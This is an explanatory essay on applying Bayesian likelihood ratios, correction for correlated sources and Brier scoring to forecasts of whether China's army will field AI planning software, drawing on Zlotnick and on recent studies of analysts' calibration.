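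Zlotnick's group had the same problem with invasions. By the time troops moved to the border, earlier threats had convinced analysts that the big power was at least trying to frighten its neighbour. Troop movements were about as likely if it was bluffing as if it planned to attack, so the likelihood ratio fell close to 1 when the warning mattered most. For a notice posted now, 1.5 is probably more accurate than 3, but the rest of the example keeps 3 for simplicity.

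### Ten articles with one slogan

Suppose the forecaster finds ten articles on intelligent command and gives each a likelihood ratio of 1.1. If the articles are independent evidence, their combined ratio is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, which raises the probability of fielding from 30 to 53 per cent. If they repeat one slogan, as the Soviet marshals repeated approved phrases, they count as little more than one article, and the probability should rise only to about 32 per cent. Treating the 40 such articles that *PLA Daily* ran in 2023 as independent would raise it to 95 per cent.

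Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a study of possible consciousness in AI systems, uses this example to explain double counting and adds a milder case. Two newspapers that took their story from the same wire report are better evidence than two copies of one paper, but weaker evidence than two independent reporters. Articles in *PLA Daily* fall somewhere between the two copies and the shared wire report because, as Lim points out, the newspaper prints nothing without the institution's authorization.

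For the cases in between, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) quotes a formula. If the errors of each pair of sources have the same correlation ρ, *k* sources are worth *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent ones. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science, derives the same quantity for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the forecaster can raise 1.1 to that power.

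| Correlation between the articles | Ten articles are worth | Probability of fielding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 32% |
| 1 | 1 | 32% |

If the articles' errors have a correlation of ρ, no number of articles can provide more information than 1/ρ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, a whole year of the newspaper's articles on AI would provide slightly less information than two independent articles. The formula assumes normally distributed errors, which suits instrument readings better than articles, so the table gives only a sense of scale.

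Counting each source once can also be a mistake. Shao and colleagues built artificial problems in which two sources each issued three reports, and each report had a 65 per cent chance of being right. Three agreeing reports from one source carried as much evidence as three independent reports when their errors were unrelated, 1.7 when the correlation was 0.3, and only one when it was complete. They then told language models to count each source once. When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule in all 744 test cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probabilities. An analyst who has a model read a year of *PLA Daily* should therefore tell it how closely related the articles are, because a model told only to ignore repeats would discard the occasional article whose author knows something new.

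### When a text deserves a higher ratio

A text is strong evidence if an army would rarely produce it without meaning to field the system. Almost any army interested in AI will print essays about it, but very few will issue a regulation ordering a particular theatre command's planning staff to use the software by a set date, because someone would have to explain a missed deadline. Suppose outsiders would see such a regulation 30 per cent of the time if fielding were coming and 3 per cent if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so seeing the regulation would, on its own, raise a 30 per cent forecast of fielding to 81 per cent.

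The PLA keeps its operational regulations secret, so analysts are unlikely to see one even if fielding is coming. Failing to find one is therefore weak evidence against fielding. With the same numbers, it would lower the probability of fielding only from 30 per cent to 24.

Texts about organisation also deserve more weight than texts about technology. The National Interest's *Cavalry to Computer* says a military revolution requires all four of Krepinevich's elements, and China plainly has the first, technology. An order creating a staff section to check AI plans, or a change in what officers must pass to join a planning staff, would be evidence of whether China is also adapting its organisation, which is still in doubt.

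Some texts should lower the estimate. For example, a theatre command officer might complain in print that staffs redo the software's plans by hand. If such a complaint were half as likely when fielding is on the way as when it is not, the estimate would fall from 30 per cent to 18. The complaint might also be a bid for a bigger budget, as Ogarkov's were, so the forecaster should not make the likelihood ratio too extreme.

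Evidence also becomes less reliable with age. Zlotnick warned that a report about Soviet policy in January was weaker evidence of policy in February, since governments change their minds. A 2023 notice with a six-month deadline is a weak guide to 2028, whether or not it led to something useful.

Orders from the top need separate treatment because they can help bring about the events they seem to be evidence of. Zlotnick's example was President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against putting Soviet missiles in Cuba. An analyst applying the method mechanically would have reasoned that Kennedy was more likely to give the warnings if missiles were coming, and would have raised the odds that they were. But Kennedy hoped the warnings would keep the missiles out. In such cases, Zlotnick advised the analyst to imagine even odds before the news and judge directly what the odds would be after it,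 then use those odds as the likelihood ratio. A forecaster could treat Xi's instructions on military AI in the same way, asking how much an order from Xi changes what theatre commands do.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 29 per cent scores 0.29², or about 0.08, if no qualifying evidence appears by the end of 2028, and 0.71², or about 0.50, if it does. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

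One score proves very little. Events with a 29 per cent chance should happen about three times in ten, so even an excellent forecast could score 0.50. A mistaken forecast can also score better than a sound one. The forecaster who counted ten repeated articles as independent, and then added the notice, would reach a forecast of 38 per cent. If the event did not occur, that forecast would score 0.14, worse than the 0.08 for a forecast of 29 per cent. If the event did occur, it would score 0.38, better than 0.50. The error would become clear only over a long run of questions.

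Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Zlotnick observed that next week usually looks much like this week, so a forecast of no change is usually right. A forecaster who gave every new Chinese capability a 5 per cent chance would score almost perfectly for years, then score 0.90 when an important one appeared. Forecasters' scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions.

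National security officials do badly on this measure when they rely on intuition. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) draws on more than 60,000 judgements from nearly 2,000 officials at four military colleges and schools. Their average score was 0.28, worse than if they had answered 50 per cent every time. Statements they thought 90 per cent likely were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they thought 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time. They were especially prone to believing false statements, which is a particular risk for analysts reading daily newspaper claims about a new kind of war.

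These were quick survey answers, mostly about current facts, and a team that works on a forecast for a month should do better. The overconfidence could also be partly corrected. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about it in earlier participants scored 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not (lower is better).

### Are the ratios just guesses?

The numbers in this example can look more rigorous than they are. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman and colleagues, 2018) reports that some scholars and officials think numbers give subjective judgements "illusions of rigor". A reader who sees "29 per cent" may think someone measured it, when reasonable changes to one assumption move the result anywhere from 13 to 44 per cent.

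Zlotnick answered that analysts who avoid numbers disagree just as much, but less visibly. An analyst who writes that a procurement notice "strongly suggests" fielding is also using a ratio, but colleagues cannot tell whether it is 2 or 20. If two analysts write down their ratios, they may find that they agree about the notice and differ only about how much the PLA would reveal. Writing the numbers down is useful for that reason, but it does not make them credible. Zlotnick conceded that much of the difficulty in intelligence lies in judging single items of evidence, which the formula does not help with.

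Past cases could replace some of the guesswork. A researcher would list military concepts that officers had written about, including the ones armies later dropped, and record which kinds of text appeared before a cut-off date. The researcher would then check which concepts the army had fielded ten years later. Suppose the list had 40 concepts, of which armies fielded 10, and the count came out like this:

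| Kind of text | Among 10 fielded concepts | Among 30 dropped concepts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article in a military newspaper | 10 | 27 | 1.1 |
| Regulation naming units and dates | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how much one error could change a ratio based on a small count. If the researcher had misjudged a single dropped concept, the ratio for regulations could be 4.5 or 9. A careful forecaster would use a ratio between the measured one and 1 until the list was much longer.

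Hindsight is the other danger. Zlotnick proposed replaying old crises using only the evidence analysts had at the time, and taking the ratios from those analysts' own estimates. For the Soviet complexes, that would mean using what the CIA wrote in 1985 about exercises and chips, without letting the collapse of 1991 influence the numbers. Mahnken's nine cases would add other countries and another period. Famous innovations are the easiest to find, so the researcher would have to search hardest for forgotten concepts.

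Abbot Smith, a senior CIA estimator, tried to calculate what share of the national estimates had been right, but reported in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that "it proved to be impossible". Others have since measured accuracy where the judgements were more explicit. Friedman cites two such studies. One found that 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts were too cautious, and the other found that 199 American judgements on nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved.

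For China, a first attempt could use Lim's collection of *PLA Daily* articles, which goes back to 2018. A researcher could select the articles from the first three years that describe a particular system, remove the repeats, and count how many of those systems have since appeared in a named exercise.
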